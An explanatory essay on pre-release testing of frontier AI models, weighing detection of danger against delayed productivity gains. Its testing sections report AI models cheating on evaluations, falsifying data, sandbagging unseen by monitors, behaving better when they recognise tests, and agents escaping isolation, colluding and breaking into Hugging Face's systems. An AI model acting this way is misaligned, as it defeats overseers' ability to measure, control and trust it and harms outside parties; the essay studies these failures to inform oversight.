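# Testing AI Models Before Release: Trading Near-Term Productivity Growth for Safety

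## Checks before release and the growth they postpone

AI developers decide how long to test each new model before releasing it to customers. Waiting gives developers time to look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and to build safeguards against them. It also means that programmers, scientists and businesses get the model weeks or months later. The simplest form of the proposal is to hold the finished model back for testing and accept that the economic gains will come later.

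This section concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that the company had held back a model named Mythos from February to June 2026 and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post hostile to the company, quotes the remark. Amodei was describing Anthropic's loss, but customers who would have used Mythos that spring also lost something.

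Much of the danger from a bad release falls on outsiders who don't share in the developer's profits, such as a hospital that loses its records in an AI-assisted break-in. This kind of harm is called a safety externality. Because the developer doesn't count it when calculating profits, the developer has reason to test less than the public would want.

### The stages of a model's life

A model can do harm, and staff can examine it, well before it goes on sale. During training, the developer first has the model learn from very large amounts of text (pretraining), then sets it tasks and rewards good attempts (reinforcement learning). Staff save intermediate versions (checkpoints) and can run capability evaluations on them, which test what a model can do, including dangerous things, rather than what it usually does. Staff can also monitor the training itself. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*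 explains that the company, which makes ChatGPT, tracks signs of misbehaviour from one training step to the next and uses them to help decide whether a run should continue.

An incident on 20 September 2026 showed why this stage needs its own checks. A research model in training exploited a faulty network setting to get round OpenAI's isolation measures and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This documentation would follow the example of safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries already use. OpenAI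 concedes that it cannot yet make a safety case for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The next stage is internal deployment, in which the company's own staff use the model for practical work. At OpenAI, staff may give the model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, which raises the risk, according to an IT之家 report based on the company's own account. The developer also learns more about the model by watching it on real tasks that no fixed test reproduces. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* assigns to this stage both tests of alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend) and close monitoring of the model's behaviour.

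A safety test completed before public release can still come too late to guard against the risks of internal use. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company reported that external safety tests had finished only after broad internal deployment. Another reported that outside testers had completed only some evaluations before that stage, those of situational awareness, scheming (covert pursuit of aims that the developer does not share) and cyber-offence.

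In a limited release, the developer gives access to selected outsiders, such as security firms or a few large customers. The developer knows who they are and can revoke their access. It can have skilled people try to defeat the safeguards, and it can learn how the model behaves in workplaces unlike its own.

Developers can keep checking a model after they release it to customers or the general public. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared several developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists during training, before deployment and after deployment among the times when such policies call for evaluations. How much a developer can still correct after release depends on how it releases the model. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can add a filter or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the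 trained model), anyone can remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, as a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, points out. The check before release is therefore the last one that can prevent misuse of such a model.

### Time, people and access

Developers can put three things into checking a model, but in public debate people tend to count only the first, calendar time. Time alone is of little use, because a model that sits untouched for six weeks is no better understood afterward.

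The second is staff and computing power. Searching for security holes takes engineers away from improving the next product, and safety tests use chips that could be serving customers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that when Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, it moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 others to follow. Amodei credits the delay with helping the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The figure comes from Anthropic alone, with no indication of how many of the issues were serious, but it does illustrate that a delay improves safety through the work people do during it.

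The third investment is access for outsiders, which requires a company to give up some secrecy and have employees spend time answering questions. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with continuing access to its models, records and staff. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a first phase of such work. According to an OpenAI post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the researchers responsible, depending on the assessment. Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the existing safeguards would catch them. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, under terms set out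 in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

The access has limits. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not pre-approved.

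Even generous investment in testing changes little if a bad result has no consequence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises this objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He notes that the major developers already test their models before release and bring in third parties, but questions whether those tests have "any teeth".

### If-then commitments

Companies first tried to give the tests consequences through the if-then commitment. Its form is: if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if it is not. The Carnegie Endowment primer works through a case about weapons. The developer first names a tripwire, here the ability to advise a malicious person so well that he would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It then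 searches each new model for that ability. For a model that has it, two conditions apply:

- the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice;
- the developer must store the weights so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them.

A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model. The first condition is hard to meet because users have found patterns of dialogue ("jailbreaks") that lead a model to break its own rules. The second is needed because anyone who steals the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

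The arrangement limits lost growth in two ways. Models without the tripwire ability are released as before, so only models that have it can be delayed. A developer that has the safeguards ready in advance loses no time. The arrangement also lets people who disagree about how near the danger is sign the same document, since they need only agree on what would have to happen if it came.

Much depends on how precisely the developer defines X and Y. Terms such as "substantial chance" and "highly unlikely" let a company under commercial pressure decide that it has not reached the tripwire, or that its safeguards are adequate. The Carnegie primer acknowledges that whether any such commitment is wise depends on the specifics.

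The idea spread quickly. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described a scheme in which developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each, and prepare to pause if the safeguards are missing. By mid-2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would have similar ones by the Paris summit in early 2025. Some developers have since retreated from their promises to pause.

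Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI itself decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. A group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the company's leadership can approve or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

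In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's coming model Astra might reach the upper threshold, Critical, in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). But OpenAI also cited a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so it might have paused even without any framework.

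Two other kinds of rule resemble the if-then commitment. A release standard permits release only once a model meets a stated test result or level of evidence, so the developer must provide evidence about every model, including those that seem harmless. A waiting period requires a fixed time to pass before anyone may use the model for a stated purpose, regardless of the test results.

### Four versions of the proposal

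"Slowing down for safety" may mean any of four policies, which postpone different things. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and needs eight weeks to test it.

A check before release can delay public access to a model. Customers get the model on 26 April, but the company's own staff may use it from the first day. The delay postpones growth in the wider economy by eight weeks, but it does not postpone automated AI research, the use of AI models to build more capable ones. The gap between what the company has and what the public has therefore widens.

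Alternatively, the developer can delay internal use. Under a strict delay, nobody in the company uses the model before 26 April except to test it. A narrower delay, like Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days, only bars staff from using the model to develop more capable successors. Customers could then have the model in March while the company's researchers wait to use it for that work, and the delay would mostly postpone growth from the next model.

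Slowing training takes effect even earlier. The developer starts the run later or interrupts it, so the model is not finished on 1 March, and the models built on it are delayed too. This version postpones the most growth. It is also the only one of the four that directly delays new capabilities, which matters if the danger begins inside the company.

In the fourth version, the developer spends more on testing without delaying the release. It hires more testers, gives them more computing power and lets outsiders start early, then releases the model on 1 March with whatever they have found by then. It accepts that some findings will arrive when the model is already in use.

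Anthropic tried the first three within a few weeks in late 2026. It paused the general release of new frontier models, put off the full internal deployment of one model, and moved pretraining of the next from November to January, The Straits Times reported. It also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to make later ones more capable. Tech Trenches objected, pointing out that Anthropic still released updated versions of two of its models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November. Both accounts can be true, since a company can slow its training while its customers notice nothing, and the productivity gains it gives up would have come the following year.

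### The main positions

The "delay and test" position is closest to the first version. A commentator in Observer wants investment in chips, data centres and research to continue as it is, with stronger checks before a new model becomes broadly available. He compares AI companies to pharmaceutical laboratories, which routinely develop hazardous compounds but must test a drug before it reaches pharmacies. The comparison is helpful up to a point, because an untested compound stays in the laboratory. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release, and checks before release don't prevent harm that starts in the laboratory.

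Others would release early and learn from use, arguing that some harms appear only when many people work with a model. OpenAI has long called its version of this "iterative deployment," which means releasing in steps, watching for problems, and correcting them. The premise is sound, since nobody can test a model in every possible environment before release, as OpenAI acknowledges. But correcting harms after release works only if a developer can notice them in time and reverse them, which is not true of the weapons case above.

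In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that investment in risk prevention was no longer enough and that capabilities must grow more slowly so that prevention can keep up. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks careful developers can build it safely. OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. In an essay of 30 November, it proposed that developers show sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

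Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Amodei's plan is far too short. He argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long the safety research will take, and eight weeks of tests on a finished model would resolve little for either of them.

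Daniel Castro argues for full speed in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*. He sees no empirical basis for estimating the probability that AI exterminates humanity, and he thinks that scenario depends on a long chain of assumptions, only parts of which researchers have demonstrated. More capable models could also give researchers better tools for finding vulnerabilities and testing safeguards, so a slowdown might delay safety as well as growth. Castro still wants serious investment in security, testing and monitoring. He is in effect defending the fourth version of the proposal, and he disagrees with the advocates of delay about whether to wait.

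## What tests before release can reveal

A developer that holds a model back for testing spends time and money to better estimate whether the model is dangerous. Two tests that take equally long can differ greatly in how many dangerous models they catch.

### From threat to decision

Testers first choose a threat and define it precisely enough to test for. For example, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with its Astra model in September, defines a Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

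The testers then build tasks that stand in for the threat. They cannot let a model attack a working hospital, so they use practice computer systems, written questions about laboratory work, or a laboratory exercise that resembles the dangerous one. None of these substitutes measures exactly what the testers want to know.

Testers next try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, because it refuses, or because the tester gave it poor instructions or too little time. Only a lack of ability is reassuring, since a determined attacker would work around the other obstacles. Testers therefore often switch safeguards off. OpenAI also counts refusals in its biology tests as successes to get an upper bound on what the model can do.

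Testers must then compare the result with a threshold. This takes judgement, because nobody can tell from a score on practice break-ins how much damage a criminal would do with the model. The developer uses this comparison to decide what to do. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treated all three models in the family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. It released them with safeguards fitted to each model's abilities.

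### What a pass is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much a developer learns when a model passes a test. Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous in some particular way. The test flags 80% of the dangerous models (its detection rate) and 10% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate).

Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are harmless. The test flags 40 of the dangerous models and misses 10. It flags 95 of the harmless ones and passes 855. Altogether 865 models pass, and 10 of those are dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance of danger from 5% to about 1.2%. In general, with a prior chance *p*, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*:

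chance of danger after a pass = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Now suppose that the models have some evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise when they are being tested, and that some dangerous ones behave well when they notice. If this halves the detection rate to 40%, the test misses 30 dangerous models instead of 10. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only to about 3.4%, a reduction of about a third instead of about three quarters, although the test takes the same work and delays release just as long.

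| Detection rate | Dangerous models that pass (of 50) | Harmless models that pass (of 950) | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% | 30% |
| 40% | 30 | 855 | 3.4% | 17% |
| 10% | 45 | 855 | 5.0% | 5.0% |

At a detection rate of 10%, the test flags dangerous and harmless models at the same rate, so the developer learns nothing from the result. Even at 80%, seven in ten flagged models are harmless, so a flag is a reason to investigate further before concluding that the model is dangerous.

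Real developers don't know these rates. They would need a collection of models already known to be dangerous to measure a detection rate directly, and the prior chance is also a guess. The arithmetic is still useful for comparing tests, and it provides one of the numbers needed to judge whether a given delay is worthwhile.

### A trial slower than the models

Researchers sometimes come close to measuring a detection rate. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI models help beginners with laboratory skills that could be misused. The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Random assignment gave 77 of them access to the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and gave the other 76 access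 to the internet alone. The participants worked without instruction through 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The scorers did not know which participants had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was not a significant difference. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterward, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

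So few participants completed the tasks that the trial was too small to settle the matter. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the actual rates, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of a beginner's odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. For a doubling, this careful eight-week trial had a slightly lower detection rate than the weaker test in the example.

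The trial was also slow compared with the pace of new models. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 during the trial, but the AI group had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 only from four days before the end. The last session took place on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. By then newer models had appeared, including specialised biology systems that make fewer errors in the work participants had struggled with. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. A developer that made a release conditional on such a trial would wait nearly eight months from the first session to the paper.

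Written tests are far quicker than this trial, but their results differ from it. Frontier models outperform experts on published tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, yet they gave these beginners little measurable help. Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations, which may both be true. Beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, in which case the written tests overstate the danger from untrained people. The participants may also have used the models badly (40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis), in which case the trial understates what a more practised person could do with them. A developer with a few weeks for testing can run only the written tests, and it needs occasional slow trials like this one to know how far to trust them.

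### When the score depends on the scoring rule

A quick test can also produce a range too wide to act on. METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that would take a person ten hours, however quickly the model itself works.

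In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. On METR's standard testing setup, Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had evaluated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR worked out the horizon in three ways:

- counting cheating attempts as failures, its usual method, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours;
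- discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours;
- counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. If a release standard had set the limit at 50 hours, Sol would have met it under METR's usual method and failed it under the other two.

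None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that gets the answer by breaking into the test has not shown that it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its skill at ordinary work. Counting it as a failure ignores the skill needed to break in, which safety testers worry about. Discarding such attempts removes much of the evidence on the longest tasks, where frontier models differ most.

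METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. It still judged, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. The judgement may well be correct, but an outside check that depends on the developer's own scores adds less than an independent measurement would. Later models have also been difficult to measure. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to automated AI research were becoming harder to measure.

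### When the model recognises the test

Cheating leaves traces that testers can find, but evaluation awareness can be harder to see. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) points out that evaluation awareness has already affected the results of behavioural tests. Several groups looked for it in GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model in September 2026, mainly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

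Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Across Apollo's tests at a high reasoning setting, Astra's chain of thought mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

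In a larger test of its own, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra and Sol each continue from the same point with simulated tools. A monitoring system flagged bad behaviour, raising 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of the test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is good evidence that openly stated awareness does not explain the whole improvement.

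However, a model may recognise a test without writing that down. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Astra's written reasoning is also a poorer guide than its predecessors'. OpenAI found that it is often shorter and leaves out more of the evidence that a monitor needs. When OpenAI gave the models instructions about how to write their reasoning, Astra followed them in 60.9% of medium-length cases, against 16.1% for Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in capability tests, it could do so without the monitors noticing. This shows that testers might miss deliberate underperformance, though not that Astra hides its abilities unprompted.

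Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked software projects outside the challenge. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it attacked them in 2 of 500. Nothing real was at risk, and Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that its surroundings were simulated. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was in a simulation, the result is weaker evidence of how it would act in the real world. The institute was reluctant to dismiss the attacks for that reason, because other companies' models had, before security incidents, wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated.

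Two OpenAI researchers, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), later measured this effect directly in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, comparing how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). A model's belief about the test's purpose seems to have mattered most. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test concerned warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. In an experiment, telling models that the task was an evaluation changed little, while telling them a right or wrong purpose shifted the results a long way in opposite directions. The researchers could match test cases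 to real ones only roughly, and six models are a small sample.

In the earlier example, a harmless model that behaves badly because it misreads the test adds to the false alarms. If the false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 30% while the detection rate stayed at 80%, a pass would still lower the chance that a model is dangerous to about 1.5%, but the developer would hold back 285 harmless models instead of 95. This error mainly reduces growth, whereas the opposite error, in which a dangerous model behaves well under test, leads the developer to release it.

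There are early signs of that more dangerous error as well. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the LessWrong forum, peralice (2026) added one line to a test, telling Anthropic's Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. Peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. Testers who ran the task many times would still notice cheating at a 7% rate, so a drop of this size does not necessarily mean they would detect it less often.

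Models' awareness of being tested is probably still rising. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz concludes that future Astra models will always know when they are in a test unless OpenAI changes course. Two models are too few to support that conclusion, but OpenAI itself says that awareness grows with each generation. Infobae reports that test surroundings that seemed real to one generation may look artificial to the next. A test can therefore detect less over time even if nobody changes it.

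### Harm during a test

To find the upper limit of a model's abilities, testers have to let a possibly dangerous model attempt dangerous things. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an example from July 2026. The company was running internal cybersecurity evaluations of several models with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have, to learn what the models could do and which safeguards they would need. The models got round the controls that isolated them from the internet, compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained limited private data.

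Copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release were mainly responsible. METR (2026) investigated independently and found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had found a way to communicate. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Others were affected too, including a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

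The design of the evaluation contributed to the breach. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on a task rarely gave up. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the breach. OpenAI says a primary driver was the agents' attempts to cheat by looking for solutions elsewhere. Very hard tasks help measure a model's upper limit, but here they also gave the agents a reason to look outside the test.

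OpenAI had an early warning in late May, when one of its teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The people who led the response to a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the earlier activity was, and the evaluations resumed. Checking for longer would not have helped unless someone acted on what the checks had already shown.

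The possible harm from a test is therefore a drawback to weigh alongside the delay. Testers can reduce it by simulating everything, as the AI Security Institute did with Astra, but Astra sometimes detected inaccuracies in that simulation. Sealing off a test more thoroughly may make it easier for a model to recognise it as a test. OpenAI has since built more isolated test environments, restricted internet access and put more computing power into monitoring. These measures make an evaluation safer to run but don't in themselves make it better at detecting danger.

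### Spending that raises the detection rate

Longer tests can catch dangerous behaviour that takes time to appear, such as a model starting to ignore its limits on the second day. OpenAI gave its staff limited access to a model built to work by itself for long periods, and saw unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed, according to a company statement quoted by Mowshowitz. It paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. More time would also have helped Apollo, which had only three days with Astra, and the biology trial, where more beginners might have finished in a longer study.

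Better tasks can raise the detection rate without adding much time. OpenAI argues that tests should match the length and mix of tasks in real use, and reports that when its models improved on tests derived from real incidents, they also behaved more safely in use. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic criticised single-question tests in a November paper, because a model may refuse at first and give way as the conversation develops. OpenAI wrote some of its Astra tests after training had finished, so the model could not have practised on them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, tasks on which cheating was impossible would have narrowed METR's range more than further runs of the old tasks.

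Developers can also test more thoroughly by using more computing power. OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of it to look for failures in its models. According to Infobae, these agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task and fabricating records without telling the user.

Assessors with access to training records can examine how a model behaved before the final test. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face breach, it found that complex cheating had become more common as training went on, and that the training had rewarded it. Staff might have seen this before July, but OpenAI found it with monitoring tools that it had improved using knowledge of the breach. If future models misbehave less in tests, METR says, they may have become safer, or training may have taught them to evade the monitors. An ordinary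 evaluation before release cannot show which, because that takes deep access to the company's internal systems. Outside assessors embedded in the company might get such access. But tracing misbehaviour to its origin in training is slow, and METR told The Decoder that a full investigation after an incident could take weeks or months.

Repeating the same test often adds only days to testing. More runs reduce chance error, which is why a larger group would have helped the biology trial, but they don't correct the bias that arises when a model recognises the test every time. Apollo's 10,000 runs measured the rate of falsified data very precisely, but repetition could not show whether that rate would be the same when the model didn't think it was being tested.

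In the earlier example, a model has passed the test with the 80% detection rate, and the developer has time for a second test. If the second test misses the same dangerous models as the first, the chance that the model is dangerous stays at 1.2% after it passes both. If the second test is just as accurate but its errors are unrelated to those of the first, passing both lowers the chance to about 0.3%. However, the two tests together would flag about 180 harmless models, compared with 95 for the first test alone.

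## What a delayed release costs

While a developer tests a finished model, its customers carry on with the model they already have. A programmer who waits three months for a better coding assistant still has the old one in the meantime, so only the improvement arrives late. The social cost of a delay is therefore:

cost of delay = (yearly value of the new model − yearly value of the model already in use) × length of the delay in years

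"Value" means what everyone gains from a model after paying to run it, which may be more or less than the developer earns. "The model already in use" means the best model available from any company. If one developer holds back a model while a rival sells something nearly as good, customers can switch, and society loses little even if the developer loses a lot.

### One late model or a late path

If US output is about $30 trillion a year and a new model would raise it by 0.2% compared with its predecessor, the gain is $60 billion a year. A three-month delay would then cost $15 billion, or a little over four hours of national output. The country loses this amount only once, because after the release output is as high as it would have been without the delay.

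The cost is larger if every later model is delayed too. Suppose AI adds 0.5 percentage points to growth each year, and the delay pushes all of these gains back by three months. The economy misses a quarter of a year's extra growth, so output is about 0.125% lower in every later year until the gains return to their original schedule. In a $30 trillion economy, that is $37.5 billion a year.

| What slips by three months | Assumption | Total cost |
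|---|---|---|
| One model | The model adds 0.2% to output | $15 billion |
| The whole path, which catches up after two years | AI adds 0.5 points to annual growth | $75 billion |
| The whole path, which catches up after ten years | AI adds 0.5 points to annual growth | $375 billion |

These totals leave out growth in the economy itself and the lower weight economists usually give to later income. The percentages are assumptions, and the cost changes in proportion to them. If the new model added only 0.02% to output, the same delay would cost $1.5 billion.

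Delaying only the public release costs closer to $15 billion, because the next model can still arrive on time. If training is delayed, the next model is late too, and the cost is closer to the figures for a late path.

Permanently requiring every model to wait three months would also cost $37.5 billion a year on these assumptions. At 0.2% per model, it takes two and a half new models a year to add 0.5 points to growth, and each delay costs $15 billion. Customers would stay three months behind, rather than falling further behind with each model, as long as developers train the next model while they test the current one.

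### From a better model to more output

The $15 billion figure assumes that the economy gets the full benefit of a model on the day it comes out. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the full benefit takes much longer to arrive. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

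Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, argues that checking AI's output takes up much of the time AI saves. In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he calls this the "verification tax". The net gain is the time saved on a draft minus the time spent checking it.

Most of the productivity gain from AI remains when its output is easy to check, but the gain can disappear when errors are serious and hard to spot. Frey cites a field study in which an AI assistant raised customer-support staff's productivity by about 14%. In a randomised trial, by contrast, experienced programmers working on their own projects were about 19% slower with AI tools. That trial used tools from early 2025, so the figure is out of date, but a lawyer who signs a document drafted by a 2026 model still has to check it.

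Frey's argument also affects how much society loses from a delay. A new model that only writes faster adds little if customers need just as long to check its work, while one that makes fewer mistakes adds more. OpenAI's testing agents have caught models fabricating records. If a developer corrects such faults before release, its customers spend less time checking, and society recovers part of the value it lost by waiting.

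Firms have also been slow to start using AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same question in the US Census Bureau's business survey. At that pace, only about 1.5% of firms start using AI every three months.

Fewer still report higher profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%, although more large companies were using AI agents widely. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo is quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) as saying that AI has brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside the technology industry.

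Slok's claim is hard to reconcile with McKinsey's 37%, though that figure relies on what managers report about their own companies. Profit is also a poor measure of the social gain. If competition forces firms to pass their savings on to customers, customers are better off even though profits stay flat.

National statistics are a better guide, but they have shown little effect from AI so far. Frey notes that US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025. A measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which removes the effect of working people and machines harder, rose only 0.2% over the year. A contribution of 0.5 points from AI would be hard to reconcile with that figure, although the figure predates the models of 2026.

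How much slow adoption reduces the cost of a short delay depends on whether firms can prepare for the new model while they wait. Suppose the benefit of the 0.2% model builds up steadily over twelve months, after which its successor replaces it on schedule. If firms can't start adapting until they have the model, a three-month delay pushes back the whole build-up. They lose the last three months, when the benefit would have been nearly complete, at a cost of about $13 billion. If they can prepare just as well with the old model, they lose only the first three months, when few would have been using the new one, at a cost of under $2 billion.

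Real firms fall somewhere between. Much of the preparation for using AI, such as connecting it to company records and training staff to check its work, doesn't depend on a particular model. A firm that has barely begun this preparation therefore probably loses little from a short delay to one model.

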